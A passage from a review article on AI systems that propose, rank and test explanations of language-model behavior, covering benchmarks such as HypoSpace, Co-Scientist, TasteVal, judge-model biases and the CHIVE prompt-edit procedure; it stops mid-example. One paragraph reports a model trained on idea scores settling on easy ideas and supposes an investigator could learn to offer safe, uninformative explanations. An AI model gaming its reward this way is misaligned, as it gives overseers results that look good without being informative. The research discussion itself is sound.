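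Two of the datasets, ART and e-CARE, come in both forms. An item from ART consists of two observations, such as a wife having a public holiday off and the couple later spending a relaxing evening on the couch. In the selection version, the model chooses between two accounts of what happened in between: they went cycling at a lake, or they had no time to do anything. In the generation version, it writes its own account. e-CARE deals with everyday causes and effects. These are the average scores:

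| Dataset | Choosing an explanation | Writing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 84.5% | 38.2% |
| e-CARE | 82.8% | 47.5% |

The gap suggests that generation is the harder part, although guessing on the two-option questions accounts for some of it. Random guessing gets half of these questions right, so a model that can answer 69 percent of them correctly and guesses the rest will score about 84.5 percent. Even the 69 percent is well above 38.2 percent, so guessing does not explain the whole gap.

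Some of the rest comes from grading, because a judge model compares each written explanation with a single reference answer and can mark an equally plausible alternative wrong. In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that grading against one reference rejects around 80 percent of equally plausible hypotheses on four other datasets. The two versions of e-CARE may also be different tasks. In the generation task as first published, the model is given both the cause and the effect and must explain why one leads to the other.

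The selection questions are also easier than most choices an investigator faces, because they offer two short accounts, one of them clearly worse. Salimi and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial system that picks one of the given options and produces no text, so it can't write an explanation. It still scored 86.7 percent on ART and 88.0 percent on e-CARE, where only two of the sixteen language-model results were higher. On True Detective, a set of long mystery stories in which the solver must weigh several suspects against scattered clues, Jev scored 36.0 percent, while Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash reached 73.3 percent.

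The averages also depend on which models took part. These were Gemini-3.8-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, and three sizes each of the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Four of the open models were small enough to run on the researchers' own machines. An investigator built on one of the stronger models available should do better than these averages, but the gap between generation and selection might not disappear.

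### Holding on to the first explanation

Investigators rarely receive all their evidence at once, so they also need to replace a candidate explanation when new evidence counts against it. Salimi and colleagues tested this by asking a model to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. Each case had 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as the group's motives, techniques and past incidents. The model received them over four to six turns and named a suspect after each turn.

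In 314 of the 400 runs (78.5 percent), the model named the same suspect every time. Only 79 runs ended with the right answer, so in at least 235 of those 314 runs, the model kept a wrong answer throughout. Changing the answer rarely helped. Of the 86 runs in which the model changed its answer, 7 went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and 2 went from right to wrong. The smallest Qwen model changed its answer in 48 percent of its runs and was never right at the end.

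The results don't show why the models failed to revise. Some may have ignored the new evidence, while others may have known too little about the groups to recognize which one it pointed to. The researchers had also turned off the models' built-in reasoning for these runs, or minimized it for Gemini, though an investigator would normally use it.

Models that could choose their own evidence had a related problem, in that their later steps were less often relevant to the right answer. In five of the datasets, the model questions a simulated patient, orders tests or inspects a failing cloud system before it gives a diagnosis. A judge model that knew the right answer decided whether each step was relevant to it. The share of relevant steps fell from 52 percent at the start to 25 percent at the end for Gemini, and from 37 to 18 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna. This decline is partly because hard cases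 last longer, so the late steps come mostly from cases that were going badly.

Only 35 percent of the runs began with a relevant step. Of those, 39.7 percent ended in a correct diagnosis, compared with 16.6 percent of the others. A relevant first step probably didn't cause the success by itself, since a model that understands a case will both choose better steps and diagnose it better. For someone supervising an investigator, though, an irrelevant first step is an early sign that the investigation may fail.

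Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers had different effects on different tasks. It helped when the explanation followed from several facts in sequence. On a set of formal logic problems, a small Qwen model improved from 13.3 to 68.0 percent. Writing out the reasoning often hurt when the model had to come up with an open-ended hypothesis. GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 76.7 to 64.7 percent on proposing mechanisms in materials science, and a small Gemma model fell from 40.0 to 2.7 percent on a task that required hypotheses in a strict logical form.

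Longer reasoning wasn't more accurate either. On short questions, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5 percent of the time when it reasoned in two steps and 53.1 percent of the time when it used eight. Harder questions probably lead to longer reasoning, so the extra steps may not have caused the errors.

The written reasoning also gives some evidence about whether models fail to generate the right explanation or fail to select it. The three models examined most closely considered the right explanation in 36 percent of the steps when they answered correctly, but in only 16 percent when they answered wrongly. This suggests that many errors occur because the model barely considers the right candidate. But the comparison is partly circular, since a model that ends up with the right answer must mention it at least once. Salimi and colleagues also found cases in which a model considered the right explanation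 and then chose another.

### Noticing a change without identifying it

All of these tasks use everyday or expert knowledge, so a model may do well by recalling a similar case. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) uses a setting that leaves less room for recall. Its framework, Elenchos, starts from a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every expression is built from functions. A program may then alter one or more of the system's rules. The tested model can compare the original with the possibly altered version and must decide which rules changed, if any.

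Models often recognized that a system had changed but had trouble identifying the change. For example, a model might notice that an expression now gives a different result but not work out which rule caused it. Models did considerably worse when several changes interacted, and often found only some of them. Steiglechner and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that more reasoning helps only modestly. Their tests included frontier models, so the difficulty isn't limited to small ones.

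Salimi and colleagues classify Elenchos as a test of selection rather than generation. The model writes out its diagnosis, but the diagnosis has to come from a fixed set of possible changes. Models still fail to work out which change fits. This supports Karvonen and colleagues' view that selection needs more work, while the ART and e-CARE scores seem to support the opposite view.

Whether proposing the right explanation or picking it out is harder depends on the case. When the behavior is known and its cause is familiar, such as bad training data or a memorized answer, a strong model will probably list the cause early, and the hard part is distinguishing it from the other candidates. Proposing the explanation becomes the main difficulty when nobody has identified the behavior, or when the cause is unusual or combines several factors. The four behaviors in the guessing test had causes that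 Karvonen and colleagues call unsurprising in retrospect, so the test shows little about these harder cases.

### Scoring a set of candidates

If the true cause is unknown, nobody can check whether it is on an investigator's list. It is still possible to check whether the list is a good one. He and colleagues propose three measures that don't require a reference answer:

- **Consistency:** A candidate must fit every observation.
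- **Generalizability:** A candidate should make predictions about new cases. The score is the share of a fixed set of test inputs for which it gives a definite prediction. (The rest of this section calls this *coverage*.)
- **Diversity:** The candidates should disagree with one another about new cases.

They illustrate the problem with a machine that turns 1 into 1, 10 into 1 and 100 into 1. At least three rules fit: the machine reverses the digits of whole numbers (so 100 becomes 001, or 1), it divides a number by itself, or it always returns 1. The three observations can't decide between these rules, but new inputs can:

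| New input | Reverse the digits | Divide by itself | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no prediction | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 52 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | no prediction | 1 | 1 |

All three rules are consistent. On these four inputs, the first two each have a coverage of 3/4 and the third has full coverage. He and colleagues measure diversity in two ways. The first, *γ*, is the average number of different predictions per input, so it is 1 when the rules agree on every input. Here, the inputs 0, 7 and 25 each get two different predictions and 0.5 gets one, so *γ* = (2 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.75.

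The second measure, *β*, compares the rules in pairs. Each pair's score is 1 minus the fraction of its distinct predictions that both rules make. Reversing the digits shares no predictions with either of the other rules, so both pairs that include it score 1. Dividing by itself and always returning 1 share three of four predictions, so that pair scores 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. *β* is the average over the three pairs, 0.75. The last pair scores low because its two rules are nearly the same hypothesis, although they are worded quite differently.

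These measures also show which experiments would be useful. Testing the input 0 can separate the last two rules, but testing 0.5 can't. Similarly, attributing the Russian replies to mentions of vodka, Moscow or Russian novels gives three versions of one idea, that a cultural cue in the prompt triggers the switch. Under all three, we would expect an English reply to an English prompt with no cultural cue. Mistranslated training data could produce a foreign-language reply even to that prompt, so it is a distinct explanation.

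He and colleagues applied the measures to nine models on 1,500 puzzles and collected 50,340 hypotheses, of which 17,835 (about 35 percent) fit the observations. For models with around 70 billion parameters, about 20 percent of hypotheses fit. Larger models did not reliably produce more diverse hypotheses. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the consistency figures in particular are probably out of date.

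Rules for puzzles can be run as programs, which makes their consistency easy to check. Explanations of a model's behavior are written as sentences, and the behavior may occur in only some of the model's replies to the same prompt. He and colleagues acknowledge that when hypotheses are in ordinary language, someone has to judge what each one predicts and whether two of them mean the same thing.

### How much of the list is missing

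Diversity shows that candidates differ, but not how many others the investigator missed. To count the missing ones, researchers need problems for which they can list every possible answer. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of such problems. In the first, the model is given which parts of a network respond when someone disturbs another part, and has to propose all the arrangements of causes that would produce this pattern. In the second, it is given a view of a stack of blocks from above and has to propose all the stacks that would match it. In the third, it has to propose logical rules that connect the traits of parents and offspring.

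They measure *validity*, the share of proposals that fit the observations, *uniqueness*, the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal, and *recovery*, the share of all possible answers that the model found. With 160 possible networks or 125 possible stacks, the three strongest models they tested produced only valid proposals and still missed many answers:

| Model | Validity, both tasks | Recovery, networks | Recovery, stacks |
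|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 57.7% | 79.2% |

The models missed answers mostly because they kept proposing arrangements they had already found. The logical rules were harder. In the most difficult version, no model recovered more than half of the answers, partly because some proposals were invalid. These models date from 2025 too, and newer ones may recover more of them.

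Chen and colleagues explain with a short calculation why more guesses may not help. Suppose there are *M* valid hypotheses and a model proposes hypothesis *h* with probability *p*(*h*) each time, independently of its earlier proposals. After *N* proposals, the chance that it has never proposed *h* is (1 − *p*(*h*))^*N*. The expected recovery is therefore

(1/*M*) · Σ [1 − (1 − *p*(*h*))^*N*],

where the sum runs over all the valid hypotheses. Imagine ten valid hypotheses, two of which the model proposes 49 percent of the time each, while the other eight share the remaining 2 percent. After 10 proposals it will have found 2.2 of the ten on average, and after 100 proposals only 3.8. Every proposal would be valid, so nothing would look wrong to someone checking them one by one.

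This qualifies the estimate of 10 to 100 guesses. A hundred guesses are plenty if the true cause is among the ideas a model proposes most often, but if the model almost never proposes it, they may all be variations on the same few other ideas.

The experimental results are consistent with the calculation. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals on the hardest logical rules, recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4 and fell by 9.9 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably help either.

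The models were also strongly biased toward simple answers. In one experiment, all seven found some of the rules with at most three logical operators, but none found any with more. Chen and colleagues then asked separately for rules of each level of complexity. Four of the seven models now found at least a few complex rules, with Grok-4 finding 17.2 percent. Overall recovery also improved for four models, but it fell by 7.7 points for GPT-5 and 19.2 points for DeepSeek-R1, because working on complex rules left less time for simple ones or because the extra instruction confused the model.

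### Getting better candidates from an investigator

The simplest improvement is to ask for many candidates before testing any of them. Repeating the same request in separate conversations often produces the same hypotheses. He et al. instead showed each model the hypotheses it had already proposed and asked for a new one that fit the observations and differed from the rest. They stopped after three bad proposals, counting as bad any hypothesis that matched earlier ones on at least 80 percent of the test inputs. Similarly, an investigator explaining a model's behavior can stop when new candidates no longer lead to new predictions, even if their wording differs.

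It also helps to ask for particular kinds of candidates. An investigator could ask separately for causes in the prompt, inside the model and in its training, and then for combinations of two causes. This adapts a method from HypoSpace, which requested candidates by complexity. That method made some models perform worse, so it is safer to add these specific requests to an open one than to replace it.

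Each new candidate explanation should come with a prompt for which it predicts something different from the leading explanation. He and colleagues link their diversity measure to T. C. Chamberlin's "multiple working hypotheses", an old rule of scientific method that Chamberlin recommended as protection against a scientist's "parental affection" for a favorite theory. Models rarely revised their first answer in the cyberattack cases, so the investigator should write down rival explanations before favoring one. Adding a second investigator that hasn't seen the first one's ideas is another simple precaution, though none of these studies tested it.

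Every list of candidate explanations should include the possibility that several causes are at work at once. The partial answers in Elenchos suggest that models tend to leave this possibility out. Models also have trouble judging when more than one explanation is correct. When Salimi and colleagues allowed more than one option to be correct, scores fell by 10.6 points on average, and by 27.7 points for the smallest Qwen model. Leaving out this possibility can make later tests misleading. Suppose a prompt mentions both vodka and Moscow, and either word alone is enough to trigger a Russian reply. Removing one word at a time changes nothing, so an investigator that considers only single causes will wrongly rule out both.

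The list should also include "noise", meaning that the behavior has no cause worth naming. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose main character's name changes from Sarah to Anna after small edits to the prompt. Such effects may have an explanation in principle, but the researchers don't expect anyone to predict them at present. An investigator that must name a cause will probably pick whatever edit came just before the change. To test whether the behavior is noise, it can make several harmless edits elsewhere in the prompt and check whether they change how often the behavior occurs as much as removing the suspected cause does.

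## Ranking candidates and choosing what to test

An investigator with a long list of candidate explanations has to decide which to test first. Editing a few prompts takes little effort, but testing a claim about training data may mean retraining the model. The investigator therefore needs to estimate how likely each candidate is and how informative each test would be.

### Ranking by Bayes' rule

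In an invented example, a model responds in Russian to an English prompt that mentions vodka. The investigator considers three causes: mistranslated training data, the word "vodka", and a Russian name in the standing instructions. Before any test, it gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, called *prior probabilities*.

It then sends the model several hundred English prompts that contain neither cue, and some replies come back in a foreign language. The investigator estimates that this result had a probability of 0.9 if the training data is the cause, 0.2 if "vodka" is, and 0.1 if the name is. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each cause *Hᵢ* after the evidence *E*:

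P(*Hᵢ* | *E*) = P(*Hᵢ*) · P(*E* | *Hᵢ*) / Σⱼ P(*Hⱼ*) · P(*E* | *Hⱼ*)

The investigator multiplies each prior by the probability of the result under that cause, which gives 0.45, 0.06 and 0.02. The investigator then divides each product by their sum, 0.53, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

If it had instead sent the original prompt 30 more times, the three causes would have given probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for at least one more Russian reply.

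| Cause | Before testing | After the prompts without cues | After repeating the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Vodka" | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Russian name | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The best test is the one for which the candidate explanations predict different results. The training-data explanation gave each of the two results a probability of 0.9, but the result of repeating the original prompt hardly changes the ranking because the other explanations also predicted it.

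Before running any tests, an investigator can calculate how much each one would reduce uncertainty, averaged over its possible results. Entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures this uncertainty. It is zero when one cause is certain and 1.49 bits for the priors above. The prompts without cues would reduce it by 0.45 bits on average, and repeating the original prompt would reduce it by 0.01 bits. If the tests differ in cost, the investigator can compare the reduction per dollar.

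The ranking can be wrong if the investigator's probability estimates are wrong or if the true cause is not on the list. Suppose the observed result had a probability of only 0.01 under the training-data explanation and 0.001 under each of the others. Bayes' rule would still raise the probability of the training-data explanation to 0.91, even though the result was improbable under every explanation on the list. When the sum in the denominator, here 0.0055, is very small for a simple yes-or-no result, the investigator should look for new candidates before it trusts the ranking.

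Another risk is estimating the probabilities after seeing the result, when almost any explanation can seem to have predicted it. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes an AI system for biological research that guards against this. In each round, a language model compares hypotheses in pairs and selects four. For each one, the system logs a prediction that would distinguish it from other explanations, along with the data it will use, before testing the prediction on patient data. It also checks beforehand whether the data can answer the question.

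### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Models choose well between two everyday explanations when one is clearly worse, but this is weak evidence that they can rank candidates that all sound reasonable. Research ideas are a harder test, and scientists have carried out enough of them to compare the results with ratings made beforehand.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas proposed new ways to prompt language models, on seven topics such as coding and factuality. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic and ranked the roughly 5 percent that remained after duplicates were removed. In 298 blind reviews, 79 experts rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, notes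 that the novelty advantage also holds when each idea counts as one data point, while the differences in feasibility are not significant.

The agent's ranking method is useful for investigators too. Models did poorly when Si and colleagues asked them to predict a paper's review score directly. They did better at guessing which of two papers a leading AI conference had accepted, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet right 71.4 percent of the time. The agent therefore ranked ideas in a five-round tournament that paired each idea with others that had a similar number of wins. To check the method, the researchers ran the same kind of tournament on 1,200 conference submissions. The top ten papers had an average review score of 6.42, and the bottom ten had 4.69. But when one of the researchers picked 49 ideas by hand from the agent's output, only 17 were among the 49 that the tournament had chosen.

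Whether the ratings say anything about results is a separate question. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each carried out one randomly assigned idea, 19 of them from people and 24 from the agent. They spent 103 hours on average and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores out of 10:

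| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones on every measure, but these differences are not significant with one data point per idea.

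For ranking candidates, the correlations matter more than the averages. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ideas. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be less exciting afterwards, with a correlation of −0.32. The samples are small. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers also lowers such correlations. Still, these results give little support for choosing ideas by their ratings, even experts' ratings.

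The reviewers' comments suggest a reason. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting that would be, so they were judging the idea's loveliness, in Lipton's terms, rather than its likeliness. After execution, they looked at the measured performance and noticed missing comparisons and high costs. Some AI ideas had also included studies with human participants, which the experts replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding the six affected ideas did not change the conclusions.

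The agent used a 2024 model, and newer systems can learn from results instead of relying on ratings. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), software carried out hundreds of a model's ideas and returned the scores. The model then wrote new ideas, some combining earlier successes and others deliberately different from what it had tried. Within ten rounds it raised the accuracy of a small mathematics model from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, slightly above the 68.8 percent reached by the best student solution in a Stanford course. It also cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the human record was 2.1 minutes. With the same number of ideas, this search clearly beat generating ideas independently and keeping the best.

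Training a model on the results was less successful. When Si and colleagues rewarded a model for ideas that scored well, the average idea improved but the best did not, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to carry out. An investigator rewarded for explanations that pass their tests might likewise learn to propose safe, uninformative ones.

### Google's Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system of cooperating Gemini-based agents that propose and rank scientific hypotheses. One agent generates hypotheses, another criticizes them, and a third ranks them in a tournament. For each match, a language model simulates a scientific debate about two hypotheses and picks a winner. Another agent then refines or combines the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.

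The results determine an Elo rating, a system that originated in chess. In its standard form, a hypothesis with rating *R*_A should beat one with rating *R*_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76 percent of the time. The winner takes points from the loser, and more of them if its win was unexpected. An Elo rating therefore predicts which hypothesis the judge will prefer. If the judge likes a certain kind of wrong hypothesis, such hypotheses will rise to the top.

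Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer Co-Scientist worked. Gottweis and colleagues stress that the system produced these ratings itself and that they are not independent ground truth. Biomedical experts also compared Co-Scientist's answers with those of three other models on 11 goals and preferred Co-Scientist's on average, but they too were judging untested hypotheses.

The laboratory experiments are better evidence:

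| Question | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukemia | Five drugs that experts chose from the 30 top-ranked | Three inhibited leukemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukemia | Three that experts chose | One inhibited leukemia cells |
| Drug combinations for leukemia | Seven combinations, each in two cell lines | Two worked better than expected from the single drugs in both lines, four in one line, one in neither |
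| Treatments for liver fibrosis | Drugs aimed at three targets that experts chose | Two reduced fibrosis in miniature livers grown in the laboratory |

Some successes look weaker on closer inspection. Binimetinib inhibited several leukemia cell lines at very low doses, but an earlier clinical trial had found it of limited use as a single drug in heavily treated patients with this disease. (Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment.) KIRA6, the one success among the drugs without earlier evidence, halved the growth of one leukemia line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for the non-leukemia control cells. But two other leukemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, which were higher doses than the control cells required.

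These experiments show that Co-Scientist's lists contained candidates worth testing, at least after experts had reviewed them. They don't show that the ranking identified those candidates. The experts may have picked them out, or a random choice from the same list might have done as well. To find out, someone would have to test low-ranked or randomly chosen candidates alongside the favorites. There were also too few tests to estimate a success rate, since three successes out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 95 percent.

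Another project is closer to explaining a behavior. Microbiologists asked Co-Scientist why certain mobile pieces of DNA occur in many species of bacteria. The top-ranked answer in its tournament was that these pieces use the tails of different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to reach new hosts. The microbiologists had already found this in experiments but had not published it. This is only one case, however, and they knew the answer when they wrote the question, as in the guessing test by Karvonen and colleagues.

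### Predicting results before running the experiment

Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how probable each result is under each explanation. Several studies have tested a related skill by asking models to predict how a machine-learning experiment will turn out.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had worked better on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even when they could look up related papers.

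Newer models do considerably better, though on different tasks. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 AI-written ideas for changing a machine-learning program, such as averaging its predictions with those of a second model. They tested each idea and asked five models to predict the program's new score from its old score and the proposed code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82 percent of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the actual results (*R*² = 0.49).

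An *R*² of 0.49 is more useful for ranking than it may sound. If predictions and results are jointly normal, the idea a model ranks first will achieve, on average, √*R*² times the best idea's gain over the average idea. This fraction is 70 percent for Opus 5.5 and 36 percent for Kimi K3, the weakest model in the study.

The models were less reliable at predicting the size of an effect. All five underestimated large changes, and Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 standard deviations when the true change was 2. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's *R*² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, and a user without access to the results could not have known which task it predicted well. The study design may have made prediction easier. To get a wide range of results, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be plausible changes that would make the score worse. An investigator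 intends every candidate to be right, so the candidates may be harder to tell apart.

Records of earlier experiments help with ranking more than extra reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 2,653 records from nine research settings, ranging from pretraining to running finished models faster. They scored how well the predicted ranking matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Adding records from the same setting raised the average score over five settings from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate comparison, adding records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

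In one setting, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level improved this measure only from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas giving it records at the lowest effort level raised it to 0.89. All 13 language models tested there ranked ideas better with records than the best model did without them. Records also helped the model choose experiments. When it picked three of sixteen candidates using records from the same setting, it lost on average 58 percent less of the best possible gain than it did without them.

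Past results can mislead if the circumstances differ. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon training algorithm would help a model, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the model already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly, even without any records of past results.

Investigators could do the same by recording every explanation they test, including the failures. A model given a record of which kinds of prompt edits changed a target model's behavior should estimate the probabilities in Bayes' rule better than a model without one, although none of these studies tested this on explanations of behavior.

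### Choosing experiments efficiently

A good prediction also makes some experiments unnecessary. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose a series of experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the tested model described each experiment in words, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the tested model interpreted the result and planned the next one. All tested models used the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill had little effect. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end GPU.

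The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the best human expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about one thirtieth of the cost per attempt. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

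So the strongest model now chooses experiments more efficiently than these experts. But each task in TasteVal had a score that let the model see at once whether it had made progress, and nobody can give an investigator a score for how close it is to the true cause. When the researchers made versions of four tasks in which the model didn't know how it would be scored, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant. The 0.54 also probably understates how the model compares with the human experts, because they had worked with the score.

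In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and they later dismissed any single improvement smaller than that. Claude also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts typically made one change at a time. An investigator with Claude's habits could mistake the ordinary variation between a target model's replies for the effect of a prompt edit, and this risk grows with the number of edits it tries.

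Giving the model more time to think may improve these habits. In one version, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished sooner. The model then often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and decided what result would make it stop an experiment. Its estimated efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no real improvement.

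### Scoring by simplicity and coherence

Some candidates are impractical to test, so an investigator may want to rank them by how good they are as explanations. Salimi and colleagues' survey of abduction cites work by Dalal and colleagues (2024) that evaluates explanations by criteria such as parsimony (how few assumptions an explanation needs) and coherence (how well its parts fit together). The method, IBE-Eval, is named after inference to the best explanation and follows Harman's suggestion that we compare rival explanations by qualities like simplicity.

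This kind of scoring takes little compute, and people can inspect the separate scores more easily than a judge model's overall verdict. Probability theory also gives parsimony some support, because the claim that both "vodka" and a Russian name are necessary for the Russian reply cannot be more probable than the claim that "vodka" is necessary.

That argument only applies when one claim contains the other. It gives no reason to prefer "vodka" to mistranslated training data, because neither claim contains the other. The vodka explanation would probably score well on simplicity and coherence despite its poor predictions. Simplicity scores would also reinforce the bias toward simple answers that models showed in HypoSpace. Chen and colleagues found that people's ratings of an explanation's plausibility did not correlate with its precision, so a high score for qualities that make an explanation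 convincing may not mean much.

Simplicity and coherence are more useful for setting the prior probabilities than for making the final decision. A discriminating test can correct a prior that put too much weight on simplicity. In the invented example, the odds before testing were 5 to 3 in favor of the training-data explanation over the "vodka" explanation. Suppose the investigator had tripled the odds of the "vodka" explanation because it was simple, making them 9 to 5 in its favor. After the test with prompts that contained neither cue, the training-data explanation would still have been 2.5 times as probable.

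### Biases of judge models

Most of these rankings depend on a judge model, which can compare thousands of candidates at little cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper 71.4 percent of the time, and its errors partly averaged out over several rounds of a tournament. But averaging removes only random errors. If a judge always prefers the first or the longer of two explanations, more matches will make the ranking more consistent without making it more accurate.

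Bias from the order of the candidates is the easiest kind to detect. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that swapping two candidates changes many models' answers. Its tests therefore present each of 502 questions in both orders and count an answer as correct only if it is right both times. A judge that always picks the first candidate would score 50% under ordinary scoring but zero under this rule. A tournament can similarly treat a match as a tie when the winner depends on the order. Gottweis and colleagues found that having the judge simulate a debate between the hypotheses also reduced this bias.

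Judge models also tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing useful. An investigator can reduce this bias by putting all candidates into the same format before ranking them. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues gave people and the agent the same template and had a language model rewrite every idea in one style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Rewriting can change an idea's content, so one of the researchers checked each human proposal by hand.

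Favoring its own output would be a particular problem for an investigator that both proposes and ranks the candidates. Bansal and colleagues cite studies in which judge models rated their own answers higher, though part of the effect disappeared once researchers accounted for the quality of the answers and of the judge. They found no such preference in their own experiment, where models were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were (interval −0.06 to 0.08). But those models were predicting a number that a training run would check, which leaves less room for favoritism than judging which explanation is better.

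Researchers often check judge models against human opinion. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that this is necessary because the quality of judge models varies a lot from task to task. But human opinion is an imperfect standard. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that uses experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers, and estimates that other researchers agree with those answers 77 percent of the time. A judge that matched the experts perfectly would share their errors, and in the execution study the experts' ratings hardly predicted the results.

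Researchers know the true cause of a planted behavior, so they can run a stricter check. They could give a judge model the true cause and a plausible false one, then vary the order, the length and which model wrote each explanation. If the judge's answer often changes, investigators shouldn't rely on it when choosing which explanations to drop.

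## Testing an explanation by changing the prompt

After ranking its candidate explanations, an investigator can test the ones about the prompt with counterfactual edits. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts an older technique from explainable AI to find what in a prompt gives a model's output a certain characteristic. Karvonen and colleagues have AI investigators run such tests on thousands of odd behaviors that nobody planted.

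### The CHIVE procedure

Karvonen and colleagues call their procedure CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. The thorough version works as follows:

1. The target model writes 30 replies to each prompt. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected they are. It investigates a behavior that scores at least 3 and appears in at least 30 percent of the replies.
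3. Opus writes one yes-or-no question that decides whether a reply shows the behavior. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers this question for every reply in the investigation.
4. Opus runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and compares the behavior rate with the original rate. Its instructions are to test the obvious rival explanations as well as its favorite.
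5. A judge model reads the whole record and scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. CHIVE averages five such scores and keeps investigations that reach 8.

The investigator can't redefine the behavior after seeing a result, because the question in step 3 never changes. The review in step 5 is a weaker safeguard, since the judge is also Opus 4.6 and may miss the same mistakes as the investigator.

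An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models: $0.20 for finding the behavior, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for the five reviews. This excludes the cost of running the target model, which the researchers ran on their own machines. A lighter version, with 10 replies per prompt, five to eight experiments and one review, costs about $0.90.

Some of the causes would be hard to guess. In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed this to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

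### Nine edits to one prompt

In the main example, a user asks Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contains a function called randomNum(max, min). The function computes

floor(*r* × max) + min,

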